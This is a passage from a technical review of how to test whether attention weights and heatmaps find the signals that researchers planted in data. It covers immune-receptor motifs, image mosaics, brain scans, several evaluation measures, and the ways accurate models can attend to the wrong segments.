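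Zhou and colleagues also object to how both earlier datasets separate an object from its background. If a heatmap highlights everything except a dog-shaped hole, the outline of the hole still shows that there is a dog, so highlighting only the background is not the same as ignoring the animal.

### Measuring reliance in each model

The closest thing to a reply is a later paper by three of the four researchers who made the bird and dog dataset, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). It describes the findings of Zhou and colleagues as consistent with its own and credits them with a method for controlling what a model depends on. Its discussion of related work does not address the objection to the earlier dataset.

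However, they changed how they establish that a network uses the planted signal. In one task, networks estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of children before puberty. After training, they added the tag to untagged images that the network had assigned to another age group. The spurious score is the share of these images for which the network then switched to "before puberty". They treated a network as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested.

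The score measures what a particular network does, so it does not depend on an argument about what any accurate network must do. A high score shows that the tag usually overrides the bones. But the network may still use the bones in other images, or use them together with the tag when both indicate the same age group. The ideal explanation in this study attributes the prediction entirely to the tag, so part of the original objection still applies. Reassigning the labels with r = 0.5 would make the bones useless for predicting the label.

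The normal networks are useful because they cover the case where a signal is present but the network does not use it. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmap methods could wrongly suggest that a normal network depended on the tag. A test with only networks known to use the signal would miss this error, because a method that highlights every tag would do well.

### Motifs hidden in immune receptor sequences

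Researchers can keep the original labels if the material around the signal is equally likely to appear in every class. Medical data are well suited to this when each patient's record is a large collection of separate items.

T cells are immune cells that recognise infections with receptors. Laboratories can read part of each receptor as a short string of letters, one per amino acid, with an average of 14.5 letters in one widely used dataset. A person's collection of receptors is their immune repertoire. A blood sample can yield hundreds of thousands of different strings, of which only a few may reflect a particular infection. Predicting the infection from the repertoire is a MIL problem, with the repertoire as the bag.

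In *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification*, Widrich, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) developed DeepRC, an attention model for this task. Like the MIL model of Ilse and colleagues, it classifies an attention-weighted average of vectors, which here represent receptor sequences. Widrich and colleagues tested DeepRC on data from real infections and on several datasets with planted signals, some of which used real sequences.

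To build these datasets, the researchers took receptor sequences at random from people not infected with cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and assembled them into 1,500 repertoires of 10,000 sequences each. They labeled 750 repertoires "diseased" and 750 "healthy", then inserted a short pattern of letters, or motif, into a small fraction of the sequences in the diseased class. Because the sequences in both classes came from the same pool of people, the model could predict the class only from the inserted motif.

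In two of the four datasets, the motif was LDR. Widrich and colleagues randomly altered one of its three letters, most often the middle one, to imitate natural variation. In the other two, they used LDR, CAS or GL-N with equal probability, with the dash marking a gap of up to two letters. They placed the motifs mostly near the middle of a sequence. For each version, they implanted motifs in either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the sequences, or about 100 or 10 sequences in a repertoire of 10,000.

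They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased repertoire above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared DeepRC with several other methods. These included a burden test, which counts sequences or fragments associated with the disease, and a support vector machine (SVM), which compares repertoires by the short fragments they contain. For reference, they also used their knowledge of the planted motifs to count exact copies.

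| Method | LDR, 1% | LDR, 0.1% | Three motifs, 1% | Three motifs, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRC | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.938 |
| Burden test | 1.000 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.891 |
| SVM | 1.000 | 0.578 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| Counting exact motifs | 1.000 | 0.704 | 0.994 | 0.620 |

At 1 per cent, all four methods are nearly perfect. At 0.1 per cent, DeepRC does much better than counting exact copies, even though the count uses the correct motifs and DeepRC has to discover them. The count misses altered copies and includes ones that occur naturally. The motif CAS is an extreme example of natural occurrence, since most of the receptor sequences that Widrich and colleagues list from earlier research on cytomegalovirus begin with it. Its presence alone therefore does not identify a foreground sequence, but its unusual position near the middle can, and DeepRC receives information about each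 letter's position.

The high AUC shows that the model found the altered sequences, but not necessarily that it recognised the motifs. Widrich and colleagues did not write random letters into the healthy repertoires as a control, so a model could in principle detect that a sequence had an unnatural middle without learning which letters were there. This would not affect a test of whether attention finds the right sequences, since the altered sequences would still be the only ones that mattered.

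A planted signal can also be too rare for the model to find. Widrich and colleagues made another group of datasets from random letters, with repertoires averaging about 316,000 sequences. When they implanted the motif SFEN in 0.01 per cent of the sequences, counting exact copies gave an AUC of 0.973, but DeepRC averaged 0.703 and varied widely between training runs. With more variable motifs at the same rate, DeepRC was often no better than guessing. A dataset cannot be used to test a model's attention if the model performs at chance on it, even though the label depends on the motif by construction.

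### Did anyone check the attention weights?

Widrich and colleagues knew which sequences they had altered, so they could have measured how much attention those sequences received, but they did not report this. Instead, they applied Integrated Gradients to the model's pattern detectors and to individual letters, and showed pictures in which the planted motifs were visible. Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each input as the input changes from a neutral baseline to its actual value.

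The design of DeepRC does allow an indirect conclusion about its attention, because the model bases its prediction on only the 10 per cent of sequences with the highest attention weights. In the dataset with LDR in 0.1 per cent of sequences, each diseased repertoire has about ten altered sequences. If attention ranked sequences at random, about one of the ten would remain on average, and about 37 per cent of diseased repertoires would lose all of them. Those repertoires would look like healthy ones, and the AUC could not exceed about 0.82. The actual AUC was 0.984, so attention must have placed altered sequences in the top tenth much more often than chance would. But the top tenth contains 1,000 sequences, of which at most about ten are altered, and the result does not show where in that group the altered sequences ranked.

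Widrich and colleagues tested the attention weights on real repertoires from people with and without cytomegalovirus. The 164 sequences that earlier research had associated with the infection received significantly more attention than the rest, and even the lowest-ranked had a higher weight than about 72 per cent of all sequences. This is encouraging, but the list of associated sequences is incomplete. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Noisy-Label-Learning Formulation for Immune Repertoire Classification*, tested a different model with a longer list of 1,085 receptors linked to the same virus. They note that this list omits some relevant sequences and includes some that also appear in uninfected people. When researchers implant motifs themselves, they have a complete record of the sequences they altered.

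### Objects on unrelated scenes

The same approach works for images if every object is equally likely to appear on every background. Yang and Kim did this in the main part of their dataset, where the objection about dogs in bamboo forests does not apply. They made 1,000 images of each combination of ten object types and ten scene types, 100,000 in total. They pasted each object at a random location and left out scenes that already contained any of the ten types of object. A network trained to name the object cannot use the scene, since a bedroom is as likely to contain a dog as a backpack. Its accuracy was 91.1 per cent on complete images and 9.7 per cent on scenes without the objects, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

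The same images, with different labels, were used to train a second network to name the scene. It was 94.0 per cent accurate on complete images and 95.5 per cent on images without the objects. A faithful heatmap of the same picture should therefore highlight the dog much more for the first network than for the second.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used simpler objects on more crowded backgrounds. The six classes were filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, which they placed on scenes from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. They varied the colour, size, rotation and position of the shapes at random, and used the same set of backgrounds for every class. They used different backgrounds for training and testing, so a network could not succeed on the test by memorising scenes. Four types of network reached about 99 per cent accuracy,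 compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

The backgrounds are drawings, so they are less natural than photographs, but they are full of small figures and objects that could distract a network. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test harder for heatmaps that highlight large, blurry areas.

Domeniconi and colleagues used the known locations to test the measures that researchers use when the correct answer is unknown. One of these, Average Drop, keeps only the highlighted part of an image and measures how much confidence the network loses. A heatmap that highlights the entire image gets a perfect score, since nothing is removed. Of the measures they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the known locations. They tested heatmaps that explain a network's output and did not examine attention weights, although the same images would be suitable for that.

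Random positions also prevent the problem of the top and bottom watermarks. Every image contains one shape, and its position is unrelated to its class, so a corner without a shape does not help the network identify the class. Empty shapes are more difficult, because to tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to check the inside, where the background shows through. Domeniconi and colleagues treat any credit given to the background as an error. If their reference mask for an empty circle includes only the outline, a heatmap scores worse for highlighting the inside, even though the missing fill is part of what determines the label. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, the effective region also includes the inside, because filling the circle would change those pixels.

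## Measures of whether attention finds the foreground

Even when researchers know where the signal is, they can score an attention vector against it in several ways. Some measures depend only on which segment gets the most weight, and others on how much weight the foreground gets, so the same input can pass one measure and fail another.

Suppose a mosaic of five photographs has a plane in the first position. An FCAM gives the photographs weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, and gives the class "plane" a probability of 0.95. Its prediction is correct and confident, but its attention is spread over all five photographs.

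### Whether the foreground comes first

FT is the probability that the focus network f scores the foreground segment above every background segment:

FT = P( f(x_i*) > f(x_j) for every j ≠ i* )

Pandey and colleagues estimate FT as a share of the test mosaics. The example counts towards FT because its foreground weight of 0.35 is more than 0.30. The size of the lead makes no difference, so a foreground weight of 0.95 would count the same.

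A network that ranks m segments at random puts the foreground first one time in m, so an FT of 20 per cent is chance level on mosaics of five segments and four times chance on mosaics of twenty. If the network gives every segment the same score, FT is zero, because the formula does not count ties.

FT does not depend on whether the predicted label is right. Pandey and colleagues therefore also sort the inputs into four groups:

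| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground ranked first | FTPT | FTPF |
| Background ranked first | FFPT | FFPF |

The letters stand for focus true or false and prediction true or false. The example belongs to FTPT. FFPT is the group that misleads users, because the predicted label is right but the heatmap is brightest on an irrelevant segment.

Accuracy and FT alone do not determine the size of this group. On CIFAR-SDC, the standard FCAM had an accuracy of 95.0 per cent and an FT of 79.8 per cent. FFPT would be 15.3 per cent of the mosaics if every wrong label occurred where the focus was also wrong, and 20.2 per cent if every wrong label occurred where the focus was right.

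### How confident the focus is

Vashisht and Ramaswamy use the actual attention weights in a focus-prediction heat map. The horizontal axis is the focus score of the true foreground, and the vertical axis is the model's score for the true class. Each axis has five equal intervals from 0 to 1, and each of the 25 cells shows the share of test inputs that fall in it.

Inputs in the top right corner have a high focus score and a high score for the true class. In the top left, the model gives the true class a high score although the foreground gets little attention. In the bottom right, the focus network finds the foreground but the classification network gives the true class a low score. The example is in the top row, second cell from the left.

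SAIF, the strongly accurate interpretable fraction, is the share of inputs in the top right cell:

SAIF = P( α_i* > 0.8 and the score of the true class > 0.8 )

The example fails because its foreground weight is only 0.35. On mosaics of five CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard FCAM had an accuracy of 75.3 per cent and a SAIF of 37.1 per cent. SAIF also excludes inputs like the example, where the foreground has the largest weight but only by a small margin, so the gap between these figures reflects more than wrong focus.

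Multiplying all the focus scores by ten before the softmax sharpens the weights in the example to about 0.82, 0.18 and three values near zero. The order stays the same, so the input still counts towards FT. It now also passes SAIF if the prediction stays confident. If the background photograph in second place had been slightly ahead of the plane instead, the same sharpening would have given it 0.82 and the plane 0.18.

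SAIF has no single chance level. Equal weights on five segments give a SAIF of zero, while a network that puts all its weight on one random segment meets the focus condition one time in five. At most one weight per input can exceed 0.8, so a suitable chance level for the focus condition is the share of inputs with a weight above 0.8, divided by m.

The threshold must also be chosen. Pandey and colleagues avoid this choice by plotting the share of inputs whose foreground weight exceeds t, for every t from 0 to 1. The curve also bounds FT. A segment with more than half the weight must have the largest weight, and the segment with the largest weight must have more than 1/m, so FT lies between the curve's values at t = 0.5 and t = 1/m.

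Vashisht and Ramaswamy lowered the threshold to 0.3 for captions of MSCOCO photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and summed the attention inside the box around the object that a word names. This makes the focus condition easy to meet for large objects, because a model with equal weights on every patch would pass whenever the box covered more than 30 per cent of the picture.

### The share of attention in a region

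Many planted signals cover several segments, such as all the pixels of a watermark. For these, Zhou and colleagues use the attribution share. If s_i is the importance that an explanation gives to feature i, the share of a region F is

Attr%(F) = (sum of |s_i| over the features in F) / (sum of |s_i| over all features)

Attribution share uses absolute values because some explanation methods give negative scores. Attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so their share is the total weight inside the region. If the region contains everything the model can use, the share should be close to 100 per cent. If a region carries no information about the label, its share should fall towards zero as the model becomes more accurate.

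The chance level is the size of the region, since equal weights give a tenth of the attention to a tenth of the segments. Whether 10 per cent of the attention is a good result therefore depends on what it covers:

- If the foreground is one word in a review of 200 words, equal weights would give it 0.5 per cent, so 10 per cent is twenty times the chance level.
- If the foreground is 20 of the 200 words, 10 per cent is exactly what equal weights would give, and the attention carries no information about where the signal is.
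- If the foreground is one photograph in a mosaic of five, 10 per cent is half the chance level.

Even in the first case, another word could have 60 per cent of the attention and dominate the heatmap.

The beer reviews of Zhou and colleagues are close to the second case. The planted signal was the choice of article, which was always "the" in one class and "a" in the other. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, only 1.09 times what they would have received if attention were spread equally over all words.

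Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, use the same ratio for images. They cut objects out of photographs, paste them onto other backgrounds and calculate

foreground focus = (foreground's share of importance) / (foreground's share of image area)

A ratio of 1 means the object gets the same importance per pixel as the rest of the picture. In the mosaic example, the plane has 0.35 of the weight and 0.20 of the area, which gives 1.75. Nauen and colleagues calculated importance with three heatmap methods rather than attention weights. One family of networks scored below 1 with one of these methods, and they suspect the cause is how the method was implemented for those networks. A low ratio can therefore come from the heatmap tool rather than the network.

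The ratio makes regions of different sizes easier to compare, but its maximum depends on the region's size. An object that fills a tenth of the picture can score up to 10, while one that fills half can score only up to 2. An average over many pictures therefore depends mostly on the small objects. With one picture of each kind, a perfect heatmap averages 6, and a heatmap that is perfect on the small object but misses the large one completely still averages 5.

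### Precision and recall for selected words

Some explanations select a set of words without ranking them, and researchers can also turn attention into a selection by keeping the k highest weights. The attribution share is then easy to game, because selecting every word captures the whole foreground. Zhou and colleagues use two measures from information retrieval instead. If F is the set of selected words and F_C is the set of foreground words,

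precision = |F ∩ F_C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ F_C| / |F_C|

Precision is the share of selected words that belong to the foreground, and recall is the share of foreground words that the selection includes. In the mosaic example, selecting the top photograph gives 1 for both. Selecting the top two lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall at 1.

The expected precision of a random selection is the foreground's share of the text, and its expected recall is the share of words selected. The best possible values also depend on how much the model selects. If articles are 7.9 per cent of the words and a model selects 15 per cent, its precision cannot exceed 53 per cent, because there are not enough articles to fill the selection. If it selects 7 per cent, its recall cannot exceed 89 per cent.

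Zhou and colleagues draw these limits next to their results. They tested models that first select words and then classify the review from the selection alone, and all but one were close to the limits. Without the limits, a precision of about 50 per cent could look like a failure when it is nearly the best possible result.

### Ranking when there are several foreground segments

A brain scan with a bleed may show it in a dozen neighbouring slices, so there is no single segment that ought to come first. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, use AUROC for such scans. It is the same quantity as the AUC for immune repertoires, but here it compares segments within one input. For an input with P foreground and N background segments,

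AUROC = (number of foreground–background pairs in which the foreground has the higher weight) / (P · N)

A tie counts as half a pair. Equal weights and random weights both give 0.5 on average, whatever the number or size of the segments.

In the mosaic example, the plane outranks all four background photographs, so AUROC is 1. If the third photograph, with a weight of 0.15, were also foreground, there would be six pairs of foreground and background photographs. The plane would outrank all three background photographs and the third photograph would outrank two of them, so AUROC would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

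Harvey and colleagues calculate AUROC for each scan and then average the results. Attention weights sum to one in every scan, so the average weight is 0.05 in a scan of 20 slices and 0.017 in a scan of 60. If they pooled the slices from all scans, a background slice in a short scan could outrank a foreground slice in a long one just because its scan has fewer slices.

The measures use only scans with a positive label, since a scan without a bleed has no foreground slices to rank. Harvey and colleagues say it is an open problem what attention should look like in such a scan.

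AUROC penalizes errors less than FT does when there is one foreground among many segments. If the foreground has the second-highest weight in every mosaic of twenty segments, AUROC is 18/19, or about 0.95, and FT is zero. AUROC also depends only on the ranking of the weights. Weights of 0.204 for the foreground and 0.199 for each of four background segments give a perfect AUROC, although the classification network receives an almost even blend of the five segments.

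The attribution share and the AUROC, which measures how well attention ranks the instances, can favour different models. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026) reports both for real brain scans, and calls the attribution share "attention correctness". The attention model of Ilse and colleagues put 0.547 of its attention on slices with a bleed and had an AUROC of 0.736. TransMIL, a transformer-based model, put only 0.435 there but had a higher AUROC of 0.792. This can happen when one model concentrates on a few correct slices and ranks the others poorly, while another ranks most slices well but gives them similar weights.

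Equal weights scored 0.359 for attention correctness on these scans, so 0.435 is a modest result. A third measure, AUPRC, summarises precision at every level of recall, and its chance level was also 0.359.

### Concentrated attention can be wrong

Researchers can measure how concentrated an attention vector is without knowing where the foreground is. Pandey and colleagues use three such measures:

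- **NNZ**, the number of weights above 0.01
- **Dist** = min_j ‖α − e_j‖, the distance to the nearest one-hot vector, which has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else
- **Ent** = −Σ α_j log α_j, the entropy, which is 0 for a one-hot vector and log m for equal weights

The printed formula for NNZ includes a factor of 1/m, which would make it a share between 0 and 1. But the reported values, such as 4.23 for the standard FCAM on CIFAR-SDC, can only be counts.

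None of the three measures changes when the weights are swapped, so they cannot distinguish a correct focus from a wrong one. The table shows this for the original example, the sharpened weights, and the sharpened weights with the first two swapped. The prediction is assumed to be correct and confident in all three cases.

| Measure | Original weights | Sharpened | Sharpened and swapped | Chance level |
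|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts towards FT | Yes | Yes | No | 1 in 5 |
| Counts towards SAIF | No | Yes | No | Depends on concentration |
| Attribution share | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| NNZ | 5 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Dist | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Ent | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | None |

The same thing happens in training. When Pandey and colleagues penalised entropy on CIFAR-SDC, the average entropy fell from 1.03 to 0.81, but FT stayed at 80 per cent.

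Their most extreme case is less convincing because the reported figures conflict. On synthetic mosaics of nine points, they tested hard attention, which passes only the top-ranked segment to the classification network. Its attention was nearly one-hot, with an average NNZ of 1.2 and an entropy of 0.10, but its FT was 12 per cent, about the chance level. They also report an accuracy of 97 per cent, which is too high for that FT. A classification network that receives only a background segment has to guess among three classes. Correctly focused mosaics could contribute 12 per cent and guessing at most 33 per cent, so accuracy could not exceed about 45 per cent. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different procedure.

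Spread-out attention is still a useful warning sign. In preliminary experiments, Pandey and colleagues found that attention was usually spread over several segments when the model was accurate but its focus was wrong.

### Baselines and best possible scores

The chance levels above assume that a model without any information would spread its attention evenly or at random. However, if foregrounds tend to appear in the same place, a fixed rule based only on position can score much higher. Such a rule can't help on CIFAR-SDC, where positions are random, but it could on brain scans, where bleeds tend to appear near the middle. A report should therefore include the score of such a rule.

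A benchmark's results should also include the best possible score, because noise can make a foreground segment indistinguishable from the background even to an ideal model. On simulated scans, the best of the existing attention models that Harvey and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.693, about halfway between chance (0.5) and the best possible score (0.884). But a bell curve centred on the middle slice scored almost the same, 0.689, without using the scans' content.

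A baseline also has to suit the measure. Pandey and colleagues compared a captioning model's attention with boxes around objects by using the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The model's attention averaged 0.54, and a vector with 20 random patches out of 196 averaged 0.24. However, the cosine is low for a vector that covers only a few patches of a large box. For a box that fills a quarter of the picture, equal weights on all patches score 0.5, while 20 random patches score about 0.16. It is fairer to compare the random patches with the model's own top 20 patches, which averaged 0.43. That is still well above 0.24, so the attention carried information about where the objects were.

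## How an accurate model can attend to the wrong segment

An FCAM can label every mosaic correctly while its attention misses the foreground in half of them. Suppose each mosaic has three segments and each segment is a single number. Background segments are 0, class A foregrounds are +1 and class B foregrounds are −1. The two classes are equally common, and the focus function is f(x) = 10x.

| | Class A mosaic | Class B mosaic |
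|---|---|---|
| Segments | +1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Focus scores | 10, 0, 0 | −10, 0, 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.99991, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.00002, 0.49999, 0.49999 |
| Weighted sum | 0.99991 | −0.00002 |

A classifier that answers A when the weighted sum is above 0.5 and B otherwise is always right. But the foreground has the highest weight only in class A mosaics, so FT is 50 per cent.

The model gets class B right by elimination. Replacing the −1 with another 0 changes the weighted sum by only 0.00002 and the answer is still B, so the answer depends on the absence of a +1 and hardly at all on the −1. The heatmap highlights the two background segments. High accuracy therefore shows that a model uses the planted signal across the dataset, but not that it uses the foreground in every mosaic.

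The focus function f(x) = 10|x| is better. It gives both kinds of foreground segment a score of 10, the weighted sum is close to +1 or −1, and FT is 100 per cent. But accuracy is 100 per cent with either function, so it is not a reason to prefer this one.

Pandey and colleagues found that training produces such models. They describe three "error modes", ways an accurate FCAM can focus wrongly, and built a small dataset for each. The segments are points in a plane, with nine to a mosaic, and they trained each model on 200 mosaics. All three models reached 100 per cent accuracy with an FT of about 67 to 70 per cent.

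### One class treated as background

The first dataset has three foreground classes, and both networks are linear. The focus score is a weighted sum of a point's two coordinates, and the classification network can separate classes only with straight boundaries.

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the problem with the focus function x₁ + x₂. It scores foregrounds of classes 1 and 3 above the background, so the weighted sum lies close to the foreground point. Class 2 foregrounds often score below some of the background points, so the weighted sum lies further from the foreground point. A linear classifier can still separate the sums for all three classes. Attention favours the foreground in two of the three classes, which gives an FT of about 67 per cent.

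Linear functions with perfect accuracy and perfect FT exist for this dataset, but training did not reach them. Pandey and colleagues plotted how often focus and prediction were correct or wrong during training, and this model converged much more slowly than the other two. At the end of training, about 30 per cent of the mosaics had a correct label and a wrong focus. They note that in a real application, such a model's focus might present a patch of blue sky as the reason for the label "dog".

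### Two wrong parts that compensate

In the second dataset, no straight line separates the foreground from the background, so a linear focus network cannot reach 100 per cent FT. The model again has three classes and two linear networks. It converged faster than the first model, reaching 100 per cent accuracy but an FT of about 67 per cent.

A simple layout (not from the paper) shows how this can happen. The background is at (0, 0) and the three foreground classes are at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The foreground coordinates add up to zero, so their linear scores relative to the background do too. At most two of these scores can be positive, so FT cannot exceed 67 per cent.

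The focus function 5x₁ + 15x₂ reaches this limit. It scores the three classes 10, 10 and −20, so the weighted sums are close to (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). A linear classifier can then label every mosaic correctly from the first coordinate alone. It assigns class 1 if the coordinate is above 1, class 2 if it is below −0.5, and class 3 in between.

If we corrected the attention so that class 3 foregrounds received all the weight, this classifier would receive (−1, −1) and wrongly predict class 2. Accuracy would fall until the classifier adapted to the corrected attention.

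### A classifier that needs little help from attention

The third dataset has six foreground classes. The focus network is linear, but the classification network has two layers and can learn bent boundaries. A good focus function exists, such as −x₁, but the classification network can already tell the classes apart when every segment has a weight of 1/9, which is roughly the case before training.

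Averaging nine segments shrinks the distance between two classes to a ninth, but it also reduces the standard deviation to a third. For example, if two classes are 3 units apart and every segment has a standard deviation of 0.1, their averages are 0.33 apart with a standard deviation of 0.033. The distance is still ten times the standard deviation, so a classifier can separate the classes without relying on attention.

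In the experiment, the classification network learned to separate the blends before the focus network had learned a good focus function. The trained focus network tended to select background segments in three of the six classes. If it had always selected the background in those classes, FT could not have exceeded 50 per cent. The reported FT was about 70 per cent, so the network still selected the foreground in at least 40 per cent of the mosaics from those classes.

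Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, describe a similar order of learning in translation models. At first the attention weights are nearly equal, and the model learns which input and output words occur together. Attention then moves to the words that the model can already translate. When they built training data that made the first stage hard, attention did not form and the model could not even learn to copy its input. In the third error mode, the first stage already solves the task, so attention has little left to improve.

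Vashisht and Ramaswamy measured how the benefit of increasing attention to the foreground segment shrinks as that attention grows. They fixed the foreground's attention weight at α, divided the rest equally among the background segments, and trained only the classification network on mosaics of five CIFAR-10 photographs. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, eventually fell to almost zero for moderately large α. They then calculated how much further the loss would fall if α rose by 0.01. This reduction became negligible as α approached 1.

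They also analysed a simplified setting with k classes, in which each class has a single foreground vector at right angles to the others and to the background. Their equations imply that the loss is

L = log(1 + (k − 1)e^(−αμ))

where μ is the strength of the classification network's response to a pure foreground. Only the product of α and μ matters, so a classifier that responds twice as strongly makes up for half the attention. With three classes, α = 0.5 and μ = 2, the loss is 0.55, and raising α by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.008. When μ has grown to 20, the loss is 0.00009 and the same change lowers it by only about 0.00002. The focus network does approach the ideal in this setting, but more and more slowly.

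### The same accuracy with different attention

Chance in training also affects where attention ends up. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) trained attention models on MIL bags of 250 instances whose labels they knew. Some bags contained random numbers and others protein measurements of real cells from breast tumours. They picked the five most accurate designs for each task and trained each 100 times from different random starting points.

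On the simplest task, with random numbers, every model labelled the validation bags perfectly, but the quality of their attention varied widely. In one design, the AUROC for finding the positive instances differed by 0.74 between the best and worst models. In the bags of real cells, the largest difference was 0.62. The models with poor attention spread it almost equally over most instances, as in the third error mode.

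The design of the bags probably contributed to this. About half the instances in a positive bag were positive, so an equal-weight average is enough to recognise a positive bag. In the random-number bags, the positive instances shift this average from about 0 to about 0.5 in each of four coordinates, with a scatter of only about 0.06. A single foreground segment among 250 would have been much harder to detect without attention.

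### Encoding the label in the choice of position

Another failure occurs in models where a selector reads the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor then predicts the label from only those features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that if the two are trained together, the selector can encode the label in its choice of features.

Suppose such a pair trains on CIFAR-SDC. The selector could recognise the foreground and then reveal position 1 for a car, position 2 for a plane and position 3 for a bird, whatever photographs are there. The predictor could ignore the photograph and infer the label from its position. Accuracy could be 100 per cent, although the selector would reveal the foreground in only one mosaic in nine.

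Jethani and colleagues proved that this strategy can be optimal. Suppose the input has D features and fully determines which of K classes is correct. A selector that picks at most one feature has D + 1 options, including picking none. If K is no larger than D, it can therefore give each class its own signal. If training also penalises every additional feature, the best solution never selects more than one.

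They demonstrated the effect on MNIST digits with L2X, an existing selector-predictor method. Its predictor was 96.0 per cent accurate when given a single pixel of each image. They then gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random selections, which had no opportunity to learn the code. Accuracy fell to 11.4 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Retraining a predictor on L2X's own selections would not have exposed the problem, because the new predictor could have learned the code as well.

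A selector can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. In three synthetic datasets, the sign of one number determined which group of other numbers produced the label. INVASE, another joint method, selected that number in only 38 to 47 per cent of cases, but its predictor could infer the sign from which group it received. On the first dataset, INVASE had an AUC of 0.803, higher than the 0.782 for REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, which always selected the deciding number.

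Attention weights can also carry a code for the label. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. To test for such codes, they trained models on IMDB film reviews and restricted attention to the first five words and four meaningless added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". The part of the network that set the weights had access to the whole review.

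In a model that simply added up the weighted words, the four extra tokens received 68.3 per cent of the attention in positive training reviews and 93.5 per cent in negative ones, compared with the 44 per cent that equal weights would have given them. The model had turned these meaningless tokens into signals for the label, with nearly all of their attention going to "A" in the positive reviews and to "B", "C" and "D" in the negative ones.

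*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with selected words. If a selector picks the full stop in positive reviews but not in negative ones, its presence among the selected words predicts the label, even though full stops are equally common in both kinds of review.

### Why an FCAM cannot use a position code

A focus network that scores one segment at a time cannot learn the code with cars in position 1 and planes in position 2. That code requires a high score for the frog in position 2 when there is a plane elsewhere in the mosaic, but the network scores the frog without any information about the other photographs. The MIL model of Ilse and colleagues has the same restriction. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) points out that an instance's attention value in that model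 is the same whatever else is in the bag.

The FCAM's classification network could not detect such a code either, because it receives only the weighted sum, which stays the same if two segments and their weights change places. Bai and colleagues note that models often add position information to the segments, which would remove this second barrier. The first barrier would remain unless an earlier layer had mixed information between segments, as happens in many text models.

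An FCAM can still encode the label in how much attention the foreground receives, because the foreground's score depends on its class. In the example at the start of this section, the foreground gets almost all the weight in class A and almost none in class B, and the classifier uses the resulting difference in the weighted sum to tell the classes apart.

### What could remove these failures

Three natural remedies are more training data, a richer focus network and a weaker classification network. The table gives the likely effect of each, inferred from how the failures arise, because Pandey and colleagues did not compare these remedies on their three small datasets.

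| Failure | More data | Richer focus network | Weaker classification network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class treated as background | Unlikely to help: the model already makes no errors | Not needed: a good function is available | Little room: it is already linear |
| No good focus function available | Cannot help | Makes correct focus possible, but does not guarantee it | Would mainly lower accuracy |
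| Classifier works from nearly equal weights | Helps only if the classifier is memorising | Not needed: a good function is available | Helps if it can no longer separate the blends |
| Label encoded in position | Cannot help: the code works on new inputs too | Could make the code easier to learn | Helps if it cannot tell which position was selected |

A richer focus network would remove the limit in the second error mode. In the layout with three classes around the background, a network that scored points by their distance from (0, 0) could rank every foreground first. But training might still reach the compensating solution. In a separate experiment with points in a plane, Pandey and colleagues used a focus network with two hidden layers and 3,000 training mosaics, fifteen times as many as before. Accuracy was 98.9 per cent and FT was 77.8 per cent. Because the dataset was different, this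 does not measure the effect of either change, but it shows that wrong focus can still occur with both.

More data helps if a classifier fits its training examples by memorising them. Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random tenth of the words in each beer review. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews but did not generalise well to new ones. The near-zero training loss that Vashisht and Ramaswamy found on CIFAR-10 may also be partly due to memorisation, in which case more mosaics would give attention a training signal for longer.

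Using a weaker classifier may not fix the problem. If the background points form one tight cluster, equal weights preserve the arrangement of the foreground classes on a smaller scale, so a linear classifier that can separate the original foregrounds can also separate the blends. Adding segments would be more reliable, because the ratio of gap to scatter varies inversely with the square root of the number of segments. In the earlier example, the ratio would drop from 10 with nine segments to 3 with a hundred.

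*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) provides some theoretical support for weakening the classifier. Its model has one attention layer and a linear output layer, and has to decide whether a string of any length contains a particular letter. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that no fixed set of attention scores works for every target letter, even with the best output layer. Training only the attention also fails. It is enough to update the output layer once, update the attention once, and then train the output layer further.

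However, the proof concerns squared error, which also penalises outputs that are on the right side of the threshold but far from the target value. With equal attention and a very large output weight on the target letter, the model could still classify almost every string correctly. With a weak classifier, minimising the loss therefore favours correct attention, but high accuracy does not require it.

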